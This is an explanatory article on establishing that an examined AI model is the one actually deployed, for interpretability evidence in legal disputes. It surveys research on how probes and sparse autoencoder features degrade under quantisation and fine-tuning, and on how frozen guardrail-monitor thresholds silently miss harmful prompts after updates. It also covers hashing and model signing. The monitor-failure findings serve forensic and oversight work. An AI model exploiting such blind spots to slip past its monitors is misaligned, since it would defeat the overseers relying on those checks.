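# Chain of custody and model identity for interpretability evidence in AI disputes

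## What must be shown to be the same model

Interpretability is the study of which values an AI model's internal numbers take while it works, and how those values shape its output. Its findings can serve as evidence. For example, a regulator may want to know whether a model was able to do something the law forbids, and an expert may answer by examining the model's internals. That answer is of little use if the expert examined a different model. In law, a chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence, when they held it, and what they did to it. For an AI model, that history has to show that the model the expert examined is the one whose behavior is in dispute.

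Concern about model identity dates from the beginnings of AI forensics. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, named the field and first defined it, as covering the scientific and legal tools for collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI systems. They warned that someone in the supply chain might have manipulated or replaced a model before it failed, and they made "model authentication" a branch of the field. They thought hashes (short values computed from a file, which in practice change if any bit of the file changes) might prove more reliable for this than watermarks trained into a model, which people can forge. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, object that a definition built on failures leaves out systems that worked as intended and still serve as evidence. This matters here because a model can break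 a rule while working as its developer built it to.

### Weights, activations and the software around them

A model's architecture and weights together determine what it computes. The architecture is the fixed order of its calculations, and the weights are the learned numbers, often many billions of them, used in those calculations. Training adjusts the weights step by step, and each set that developers save along the way is a checkpoint. Edwards, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics*, explain that a model file usually holds both architecture and weights, but that developers can save only some parts. Anyone who opens a file of weights alone must supply the right architecture from elsewhere.

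Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while processing an input. At each layer, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token (a word or fragment of a word) and passes the list to the next layer. Unlike weights, which stay the same from one request to the next, activations differ with every input and are normally discarded once the model has answered.

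Providers often shrink a model before serving it. Quantisation does this by storing the weights, and sometimes the activations, with fewer bits. A 16-bit format has 65,536 possible patterns for each number, and a 4-bit format has 16. In a simple scheme, the software picks a step size *s* for a block of weights, stores each weight *w* as the whole number *q* = round(*w*/*s*), and computes with *s* × *q* instead of *w*. With a step of 0.02, a weight of 0.0537 becomes 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the file to roughly a quarter of its size and slightly changes nearly every weight.

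Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, usually to teach it a task or a style. An adapter has a similar effect without changing the main weight file. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, and a LoRA of rank 16 adds 131,072, less than 1% of that. The adapter can be stored in a separate small file, in which case examining the main file won't reveal it.

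Serving software loads the weights in a particular number format, along with any adapters. It puts the provider's standing instructions before the user's text and picks each token from the probabilities the model computes. Staeves and colleagues point out that people who think they are talking directly to a model such as ChatGPT or Claude are using a larger system that checks inputs and processes outputs. In a dispute, the deployed model therefore means the weights together with the number format, adapters, instructions and software that served users at the time.

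### What the analyst's tools take in and report

A probe is a small classifier. To build one, an analyst collects activations from one layer on inputs with known labels, such as honest and deceptive statements. The analyst then fits a direction *v* and an offset *b* so that the score *v*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations, separates the two groups. The score for a new input measures how strongly its activations resemble those of one group.

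A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in the same kind of list and turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Training pushes it to rebuild the original activations from as few active features as it can. Analysts label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Circuit analysis needs the running model as well as its activations. The analyst typically runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this for many components gives a diagram of the ones that produce a behaviour and the connections between them.

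All three depend on activations, which depend on the exact weights and input. A mismatch between models can therefore change the finding, and researchers have measured by how much.

### Four links between a conversation and a report

In March, a hypothetical firm served a chatbot from a 4-bit copy of its model with an adapter. A regulator holds transcripts of some of the conversations and accuses the firm of breaching a red line that month. The red line is a binding prohibition on giving users working help with attacks on computer networks. In June the firm hands over a 16-bit file. Its expert runs a probe on that file and reports no sign of the forbidden capability.

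The expert's report bears on the accusation only if four separate things are true. The disputed conversations must have come from a particular deployed model. The file preserved as the reference copy must represent that deployed model. The copy the analyst ran, called the examined copy, must match the reference copy. And the reported activations must have come from the examined copy. If any of these is false, the expert may still be entirely right about the file, but the report doesn't bear on what happened in March.

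A product name and a date may not identify the model that produced a conversation. Many services route requests among several models, so two people using the same product on the same afternoon may get answers from different weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list hidden routing and silent updates by providers among the reasons investigators struggle to reproduce an AI system's behaviour. Providers also change models openly. OpenAI withdrew its model o3 from ChatGPT on 26 August 2026 but left it available to programmers, according to release notes cited in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026). Logs can also be wrong, as when one records the version that staff meant to launch instead of the one that was running. Someone may also replace a model deliberately. Edwards and colleagues imagine a hospital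 classifier that suddenly starts giving fatal advice on surgery, and their first hypothesis is that an attacker has replaced the whole model, perhaps leaving a download command in the system logs.

In the hypothetical case, the obvious weak point is the link between the deployed model and the reference copy. The firm served a 4-bit model but handed over a 16-bit file. There may be an innocent reason, since a developer may archive the 16-bit checkpoint, make smaller copies for serving and discard them at the next release. The regulator could ask the firm to quantise the file again, but a different tool or setting can produce a different 4-bit copy from the same source. The missing adapter is the more serious gap, because it may be the source of the forbidden behaviour. The model that ran in March could have been made from the 16-bit file even if the file alone doesn't produce that behaviour.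 A dishonest firm could also submit a file that it had retrained in May to be harmless, and a careless one could pick the wrong checkpoint from a folder of similar names. Sometimes the firm has nothing left to hand over. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, note that a developer may update or retire a model before anyone can examine the version responsible.

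A hash can show that the examined copy is an exact copy of the reference file, but the model can still change when the analyst loads it. Loading software may convert the numbers to another format by default. An analyst with too little memory may quantise the model to make it fit, which is ordinary laboratory practice but changes the exhibit in a dispute. Someone may forget the adapter, or pair the weights with the wrong tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Either side could also tamper with the weights deliberately, since an accuser's expert also has something to gain from altering them.

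Even with the right model loaded, the reported activations may not be the relevant ones. If an analyst leaves out the firm's standing instructions, the model receives a different input from the one it received in March. An analyst can also easily read layer 21 instead of layer 20, and that mistake is hard to spot afterwards. Graphics processors add numbers in different orders depending on how many requests they handle together, so small differences can appear even when nobody has made a mistake. A dishonest expert could also run the test forty times and report only the best run.

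Results can also be lost. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI, the news publishers' lawyers searched OpenAI's training data on machines OpenAI provided. As Cen and colleagues recount, the programs and search results on one of those machines were lost after more than 150 hours of work, and what remained was too unreliable to use. The newspaper blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machine. Activations saved on an opponent's hardware would be at the same risk.

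### Model version attestation and the order of volatility

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing connection between behaviour and model "model version attestation". It is a verifiable, timestamped binding between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving context that produced it. In their invented example, a financial adviser chatbot steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The regulator can preserve only transcripts and whatever version names it has been given, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. Without the binding, an outside investigator has to assume that the model under test is the one that caused the harm, and usually cannot check. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think the record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act point toward such a mechanism, but the Act does not define one.

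Hardware attestation, a statement signed by a chip about the software and data it was running, is one possible way to produce the binding, but the two are not the same. Whatever the method, someone must have captured the evidence at the time of the event. The hypothetical firm cannot create in June a contemporaneous record of what it served in March. Even a perfect record from March would not show what the expert later loaded, so the binding connects only the event to the deployed model, and the later steps need other evidence.

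How much an investigator can still recover depends on what has survived. RFC 3227, a guideline for investigators of ordinary computers, advises them to collect the most fleeting evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt the idea to AI systems in nine layers, starting with whatever vanishes soonest:

1. Accelerator memory, which holds the activations and other working state on the processor.
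2. The assembled context window: everything the model received, including hidden instructions and retrieved text.
3. Network traffic and calls to outside tools while in transit.
4. The host computer's memory, with the state of the serving software.
5. Serving and inference logs, where the provider kept them.
6. The document stores from which the system retrieves text, which change as people add and remove material.
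7. Records of an AI agent's actions, and its accumulated memory.
8. Checkpoints and weights.
9. Training data and the record of how the developer made the model.

Activations are at the top of the list and weights are near the bottom. The paper calls recovering activations largely aspirational with current tools, unless someone installed recording equipment before the incident. Interpretability evidence about a past event is therefore nearly always a reconstruction, in which someone runs the old input through surviving weights and computes new activations. An investigator with a seized hard disk can go back to the same stored bits, but the analyst in June has only activations computed in June. They are evidence about March only to the extent that the model, the input and the settings are the same.

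The paper also observes that the durable layers usually stay with the provider, where the people who first notice the harm can't reach them. Its ranking is a proposal that nobody has yet tested across a body of real investigations, and it perhaps overstates how durable weights are. A file does not decay, but a provider that ships a new 4-bit copy every month has little commercial reason to keep the old ones, so the March copy may be gone by April even if the checkpoint it was made from survives for years.

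### What courts have ruled so far

No court or tribunal is known to have decided whether a model whose internals an expert had analysed was the model that had been in use. Such a ruling may exist, since orders on access to evidence are often hard to find in court dockets, as Cen and colleagues found when they compiled thirteen disputes and groups of disputes over AI and older automated systems. Their table contains no such ruling.

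The nearest American precedent, *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), concerns software versions. The Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court ordered that a murder defendant's expert receive the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, along with its change logs and other development records. Cen and colleagues add that the version used against Pickett was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. The prosecution was using tests of older versions as evidence about a newer one, much as the 16-bit file is used in place of the 4-bit one.

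Other authorities have made findings about the contents of models without directly addressing the identity problem. The Munich Regional Court held on 31 July 2026 that two versions of the music generator Suno contained copyrighted songs. It inferred this from the similarity of their outputs to the originals, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. The judgment is not final. In an administrative decision in January 2026, South Korea's science ministry dropped Naver Cloud from a national AI competition for lack of originality, according to The Korea Times article *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The Asia Business Daily says the reason was its reuse of weights from Alibaba's Qwen model.

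On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared two companies' models and ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, against a rival whose app also turned selfies into cartoon characters. The National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court found the models highly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers (the parts that process images), and noted that the rival had produced no evidence of substantial differences. High similarity was enough because the dispute was about copying between competitors. It would not be enough in the hypothetical case, because the 16-bit file and the March model could be nearly identical by that measure and still differ by the one adapter that matters.

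## What changes inside a model when it is quantised, fine-tuned or updated

The regulator in the hypothetical case has a 16-bit file and wants to know about a 4-bit model with an adapter. If most of what an analyst finds in the file also holds in the model, the mismatch hardly matters. Researchers usually test this by building a tool to detect a property in one model, freezing the tool, and applying it to the activations of an altered copy. If the tool still works, the two models encode the property in much the same way. Failure is harder to interpret, because the altered model may still encode the property in a form the tool cannot detect.

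### SAE features after quantisation

The measurement closest to the hypothetical case comes from *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026). Duan took Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with about two billion weights, and an SAE that other researchers had trained on one of its middle layers. Duan rounded the model's weights to 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 bits, ran every copy on the same 500,000 tokens, and passed the activations through the SAE. Since the SAE and the text stayed the same, any change in the features came from the rounding.

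For each feature, Duan computed the token-by-token correlation between its strength in the original model and in the rounded copy. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Duan classed features above 0.9 as surviving, those from 0.5 to 0.9 as degraded, and those below 0.5 as damaged. Duan excluded features active on no more than one token in a thousand, leaving 7,144.

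| Bits per weight | Features surviving | Features damaged | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Engineers often use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, to decide whether a compressed model is good enough to serve. At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though nearly a fifth of the features fell below the 0.9 line. In another test that gave the model more context, it also improved at 6 bits, where only half the features survived. A firm that shows its quantised model predicts text as well as the 16-bit file therefore hasn't proved that the two are equivalent for interpretability purposes. The starting perplexities were high for a model of this kind (459 in the main test and 46 in the other), so the improvements may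 be a quirk of the set-up, but the feature counts don't depend on perplexity.

These survival rates depend on the threshold Duan set for counting a feature as surviving. On Pythia-70M, a far smaller model, 62% of features survived at 6 bits with a threshold of 0.9, but 80% would have survived with a threshold of 0.8 and only 44% with 0.95. Most of the features that failed at 6 bits were degraded but still present. Strong features also survived much more often than weak ones. At 6 bits, 92% of the quarter of Gemma's features with the highest peak strength survived, against 5% of the quarter with the lowest. An expert whose finding rests on one strong feature is therefore in a better position than one who relies on many weak ones.

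The 4-bit figure is probably too pessimistic for the hypothetical firm. Duan simulated quantisation with simple rounding, whereas serving software often uses methods designed to reduce the error. A firm would also be unlikely to serve a copy whose perplexity had risen by 46%.

Research on pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero, gives a milder result. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, zeroed half the weights in the main matrices of Gemma-2-2B and of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. SAEs trained on the original models worked only slightly worse on the pruned models than SAEs trained specifically for them. But Gupte and colleagues mainly measured the performance of each SAE as a whole, including how well its features together rebuild the activations. Those scores can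 stay high while individual features change, so they don't establish that the particular feature an expert testifies about survived pruning.

### Probes after quantisation and fine-tuning

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, or AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

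In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), Duan trained probes on the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous. Duan then altered the models in twelve ways and tested the probes on the altered models without retraining them, at six layers and with five versions of each probe. Some quantised copies of Gemma did not exist, which left 2,520 combinations to test. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a large drop.

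Large drops occurred in 1.9% of the 840 quantised cells, and AUROC never fell below 0.70, the level at which Duan called a probe unusable. Fine-tuning did far more harm. Large drops occurred in 43% of cells with a LoRA adapter and 54% with QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a model already quantised to 4 bits. The probe became unusable in about one in seven fine-tuned cells. Results were almost the same whether the adapter was merged into the main weights or loaded separately. These figures support treating the missing adapter as the regulator's main worry.

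The damage also depended on what the probe was built to detect. Across all the alterations, 57% of cells for personal information showed a large drop, against 8% for the probe that separated dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous. The choice of adapters may explain some of that gap, since two of the seven fine-tuned versions of each model had been trained to handle personal information differently.

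In most cases the information was still in the model, but the old probe was no longer aligned with it. New probes that Duan trained on the altered models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a separate test, this method fixed all 111 cells that needed fixing. Both repairs require the altered model, so an analyst with an outdated probe can use them only if they have the March weights.

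Duan's two studies report different results, but both can be right. Half of Gemma's SAE features failed at 6 bits, while probes worked almost as well after quantisation as before, even at 4 bits. The difference is partly due to the quantisation, because the probe study used methods that real services use and the SAE study used plain rounding. The instruments also differ. A probe combines thousands of activation values into one score for a property that the analyst already knows is easy to detect, and many small rounding errors tend to cancel in the sum. An SAE has to separate thousands of signals, many of them faint. The SAE test was also stricter, since it required a token-level correlation above 0.9, while the AUROC used for probes measures only whether harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones. A court would therefore need to know which kind of instrument the expert had used.

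Quantisation may change what a probe measures even when the probe keeps working. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, studied the "refusal direction" (the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones) in a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. Two identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1. The original model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with that of a simulated 8-bit copy. The similarity fell to 0.9647 for a 4-bit copy, an angle of about 15 degrees.

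Such a number means little unless we know how much the estimate varies on an unchanged model. If an analyst splits the prompts in half and estimates the direction from each half, the two estimates won't match exactly. Varshney gives their expected similarity as 1/(1 + 4/*κ*), where *κ* = *nρ*²/*d*. Here *n* is the number of prompts of each kind, *d* is the number of activation values in the layer, and *ρ* is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread of a single activation value. With *n* = 89, *d* = 1,536 and *ρ* = 61.3, *κ* is about 218 and the expected similarity is 0.982. Inside the 4-bit model, the halves agreed to 0.980, give or take 0.005. The measured 0.9647 is well below that, so quantisation had turned the direction. An expert who reports a similarity of 0.996 between two copies without saying how many prompts were used has therefore shown very little. Varshney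 found a published result with the same omission.

A direction can still be useful after a small rotation. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) reports tests of steering, which here meant changing a model's activations to make its output less toxic. Refitting the intervention on an 8-bit copy changed it no more than refitting it on the original model did. Refitting on a 4-bit copy changed it two to four times as much, but interventions fitted at full precision still reduced the copy's toxicity.

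A model's behaviour can also change while a probe's readings still look normal. Varshney cites experiments by Sahil Kadadekar in which the refusal rate of 4-bit models on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, although the quality of their output was maintained. Probes were poor at detecting the damage. If the accusation is that a model gave forbidden help, a change in how often it refuses is central to the case.

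### How a threshold fails while AUROC stays the same

A probe produces a score, but an expert is usually asked for a yes or no, so the analyst picks a threshold and flags anything that scores at or above it. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't show whether an old threshold still works.

Suppose four harmless prompts score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four harmful prompts score 3.5, 5, 6 and 7. The harmful prompt scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, so AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. A threshold of 4.5 flags three of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. If an update adds 2 to every score, the ranking and therefore AUROC stay the same, but the same threshold now flags all four harmful prompts and two harmless ones. If the update subtracts 2 instead, AUROC is again unchanged, but the threshold flags only one harmful prompt.

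Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that this happens with real releases. They trained a probe for harmful prompts on the base version of Mistral-7B, an open model, and set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. When they applied the same probe and threshold to the chat version, which Mistral had made by training the base model further, 15.12% of harmless prompts were flagged. AUROC fell only from 0.9170 to 0.9112. If the scores followed a bell curve, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations would be enough to turn 1% into 15%.

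Missed detections are worse for the regulator than false alarms. When Mistral updated its chat model from version 0.1 to version 0.2, the share of harmful prompts caught by a frozen threshold fell from 74% to 37%, although AUROC fell by only about 0.004. An expert who reused one version's threshold on another could report no sign of the forbidden capability just because all the scores had fallen.

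Shire and Kim made 18 such comparisons. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of them, fell by at least half in one, and changed less in the other seven. Duan's AUROC criteria would not have revealed a problem in any of the 18. Most of the large shifts occurred between a base model and its chat version, but those tests also used a different prompt format from most of the others, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed. Over four steps late in the training of two other models, the rate changed by between −22% and +6%, which suggests that neighbouring checkpoints may sometimes be similar enough to share a threshold.

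A uniform shift in the scores explains much of this, but not all. Shire and Kim could account for the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of 63 tests using only the change in the average score. Adding the change in the spread of the scores raised that to 90%.

The fix is to reset the threshold by running known harmless prompts through the new model. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim reported this, the rate returned to within about 4% of its target. Resetting the threshold works less well if the update has weakened the signal itself. In Varshney's simulated data, a pure shift cut accuracy from 73.5% to 55% with no change in AUROC, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When the signal had weakened, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy. An expert who has recalibrated should therefore be able to say which problem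 that fixed. Varshney recommends comparing the two models' scores prompt by prompt to find out.

Hardware differences are far too small to explain these failures. Shire and Kim ran identical Mistral weights on two generations of Nvidia processor, and the activations matched bit for bit at only one of the 17 layers they checked. Yet the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged changed by less than 0.3% in relative terms. These numerical differences still matter when someone replays a logged conversation and expects an exact match.

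### How far findings carry over to other models

Large internal changes can leave a probe's ranking intact. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models of 7 to 32 billion weights. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to a chat version of the same base model and to a version that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning text written by its stronger model R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, more than Varshney found at 4 bits. But the changes in AUROC ranged only from −0.011 to +0.027 on one set of prompts, and from −0.015 to +0.053 on another that Tsatsos had not used for training.

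A probe's score depends only on movement along its own direction, so activations can move a long way at right angles to it without affecting the score. This may explain why Tsatsos found that the size of the rotation was a poor guide to whether the probe still worked. Thresholds again transferred less well than rankings. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the DeepSeek versions.

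Such heavy retraining did surprisingly little harm, given that small LoRA adapters caused large drops in 43% of Duan's cells. The choice of task may partly explain the difference. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless questions use alarming words, and Duan's most stable probe used the same set. Tsatsos also chose the layer where the base model separated the prompts best, as Shire and Kim did, while Duan tested six fixed layers whether or not they suited the task. Shire and Kim compared their results with Duan's but did not explain the difference. For now, a party can't assume that a probe survives fine-tuning just because one survived in another experiment.

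SAEs show a similar pattern. Tsatsos describes work by Connor Kissane and colleagues, who applied an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version. When they replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the chat model kept 98.85% of its ability to predict text by their measure, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. For an early two-billion-weight Gemma model, an SAE trained on the base version reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly.

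Repairing an old SAE may also leave its labels unreliable. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) applies an SAE made before the first round of training to models trained over several rounds on generated text. The SAE fitted each generation worse than the last. Training the SAE further restored most of its ability to reconstruct the activations, but a classifier using only its few most informative features still did worse than before. An expert would typically name those few features in a report.

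Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes between models that different companies had trained separately. Ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, even though the two models have the same number of layers and of activation values per layer. So they chose several hundred reference texts, called anchors, and described each new text by the angles between its activations and those of every anchor. This gives a list of the same length for a model of any size, with each position referring to the same anchor. Probes trained on these lists in one model kept, on average, at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC in another. At 85%, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 in the first model would have an AUROC of 0.84 in the second.

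The method sometimes failed without warning. A probe trained on another model to predict success on maths problems was close to chance on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.52, although a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.79. Even when a probe works on the file in evidence, that doesn't show that the file is the model in dispute, because the probe may also work on another company's model.

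### Differences that come from the analyst

All of these experiments changed the weights and kept the analysis the same. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, kept the weights fixed and varied the analysis. The study used one model (GPT-2 small) and one task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Mahale used a published software library to look for the circuit responsible, and varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to disable a component, how to score the result, and how large a circuit to accept. Every option came from a published implementation.

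Mahale counted 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, describing which layers mattered most and how many components took part. Although the weights were the same throughout, two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28%) to late layers.

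Some of that disagreement is about the size of the circuit. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the rate fell to 27.1%, which is probably the fairer figure for a dispute about where in the model something happens. Agreeing on the scoring method lowered the rate for the full statements more than agreeing on any other single choice, but only to 59.4%. The grid also gives every combination equal weight, although two experts trained in the same tradition might well choose similar settings. A larger model or a different task could give quite different figures.

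Mahale's percentages and Duan's measure different things, so subtracting one from the other can't show whether weights or analysts matter more. Both show that matching weights don't guarantee matching reports. If the regulator's expert and the firm's expert disagree, the first step is to run both analyses on the same file with the same settings. Only the disagreement that remains when each side's settings are applied to both files can be attributed to the files.

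### Which findings need the exact weights

The regulator needs the exact deployed model, including its number format and adapter, for any claim about a particular SAE feature or circuit component, a score near a threshold, or how readily the model refused. A missing adapter most weakens claims that something is absent. None of these experiments tested whether a finding of absence carries over to a fine-tuned model, and it would be unsafe to assume that it does.

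A closely related model may be good enough for a broader claim, for example that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones internally. The case for using one is strongest if the two models differ only by careful quantisation. If the firm has lost its 4-bit copy but still has the adapter, its expert could quantise the 16-bit file in several plausible ways, add the adapter to each copy, and check whether the finding holds in all of them. This would show whether the finding depends on the missing quantisation details, though it would not recover the March model. The expert could not do the same for a lost adapter, because there is no short list of plausible adapters to try.

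Most of the models in these experiments had between 70 million and 32 billion weights. Bakker and Louizos used the largest, a 70-billion-weight Llama model, in a single test. The models in a serious dispute will probably be much larger, and it isn't clear whether size would make findings more or less robust. An expert who relies on transfer should therefore measure it on the models in the case.

An analyst needs to identify their own tools as carefully as the model's weights. A probe's result depends on its direction and offset, the figures used to scale the activations, the layer and token positions it was applied to, the threshold, and the prompts used to set the threshold. Changing any of these can change the result on an identical model. Duan cites research by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showing that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially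 different features, so a feature's number identifies it only within the SAE file it came from. Results also depend on the version of the code. One of the seven circuit-finding methods in Mahale's chosen library crashed every time on the library's own standard task, and a later version that fixed the fault could produce circuits that the faulty version could not. The tools and code are usually much smaller than the model, and an analyst can hash them along with the weights.

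## Hashes, signatures and rebuilding a quantised copy

Many interpretability findings hold only for the exact weights that produced them, so both sides in a dispute need a way to show that two files are identical. Hashing does this with little computation. SHA-256, the function most signing tools use, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same value. The hypothetical firm can hash its 16-bit file in its own data centre, and the regulator's analyst can hash the copy that arrives. The copy is exact if the two values match.

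### From a file to a signed and dated list

If a whole model has a single hash, checking any part means reading all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in stages. Suppose a model is split into four pieces. The software hashes each one to get *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄, then hashes *h*₁ with *h*₂ to get *h*₁₂, and *h*₃ with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄. Hashing *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ gives the root, which changes if any piece changes. To prove that the third piece belongs to the model, the firm hands over that piece along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The checker computes *h*₃, then *h*₃₄, then the root, and compares it with the root the firm published earlier.

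*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a tree of this kind for large models, with one piece for each array of weights. A firm that wanted to keep most of its weights secret could then disclose a few layers and prove that they came from the registered model. Comparing the trees of two copies from the root down also shows which layers differ. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that a quantised model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks, and that proving one of them belongs to the model takes about 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. Proofs this small make it practical to check a random sample of blocks, though a sample can easily miss a few altered ones.

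A release also includes a tokenizer and configuration files, which affect what the model computes. A manifest lists every file with its hash. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, settled on in June 2025. The format keeps the signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

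A signature alone doesn't establish when the firm made it, since a signer can enter any date. Sharif's draft refers to trusted timestamping under the RFC 3161 standard. The firm sends the hash of its manifest, but not the weights, to an outside timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the hash and time together.

### What a match or a mismatch shows

Suppose the firm first hashes the file when handing it over in June. A later match proves that nobody has changed the file since then, but the firm could have retrained the model in May. If the firm had also timestamped a hash in February and the June file matches it, the file already existed in February, because nobody could train a model in May to match a hash recorded three months earlier.

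The firm could still have cheated by timestamping several models in February, including a harmless one that it never meant to serve, and producing whichever suited it in June. A regulator could prevent this by requiring firms to register one manifest for each release, under the release's name and before launch.

Even then, a match doesn't show that the firm served the file. A firm can sign one model and load another, by mistake or on purpose, and the stored file looks the same either way. Evidence of which model was served has to come from the service itself or the machines that ran it.

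A hash mismatch does not by itself show tampering, because a model's files can change while its weights stay the same. OWASP CycloneDX's guide to machine-learning bills of materials, the *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, gives the example of a Qwen model whose weights are split across eight files. Joining them into one changes the hashes but none of the weights. Converting a model to another file format has the same effect if the new format keeps every value. Saving 16-bit numbers in a 32-bit format preserves their values, but going the other way may round them. Liu and Tsai converted one model with a newer version of the conversion program and got identical weights but different metadata, so a hash of the whole file would not have matched.

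Some mismatches come from the checking procedure. IBM signs its Granite models and tells users to check, before verifying one, that nobody has added, removed or modified files in the local folder. The signing library also supports two hash functions and can hash files whole or in pieces, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. Two people can therefore compute different values for the same file without either making a mistake.

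To fix this, both sides can hash the weights separately from their packaging. They agree on an order for the arrays and a number format, then hash each array. If all the array hashes match but the whole-file hash differs, the difference is in the packaging. The analyst should still examine that difference, because the packaging can include the tokenizer or the template that arranges the user's text.

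### What current signing schemes leave out

Most model signing today builds on Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software. In the process that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, a developer or training program first proves its identity through a login provider. Sigstore then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The software signs the model and stores the signature and certificate in a public log. The log helps a company notice if an insider has signed a model in its name, and users can check the signature long after the certificate expires. *Sentry* (2025) explains that users do this by recomputing the hash of what they received and verifying the signature against it.

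The public log also records when the signature was made, which is useful in a dispute because the date doesn't depend on the firm's word. But Maruseac and colleagues also allow OMS signatures that use private Sigstore installations, self-signed certificates or bare keys. A firm that uses one of these may control the only evidence of who signed and when.

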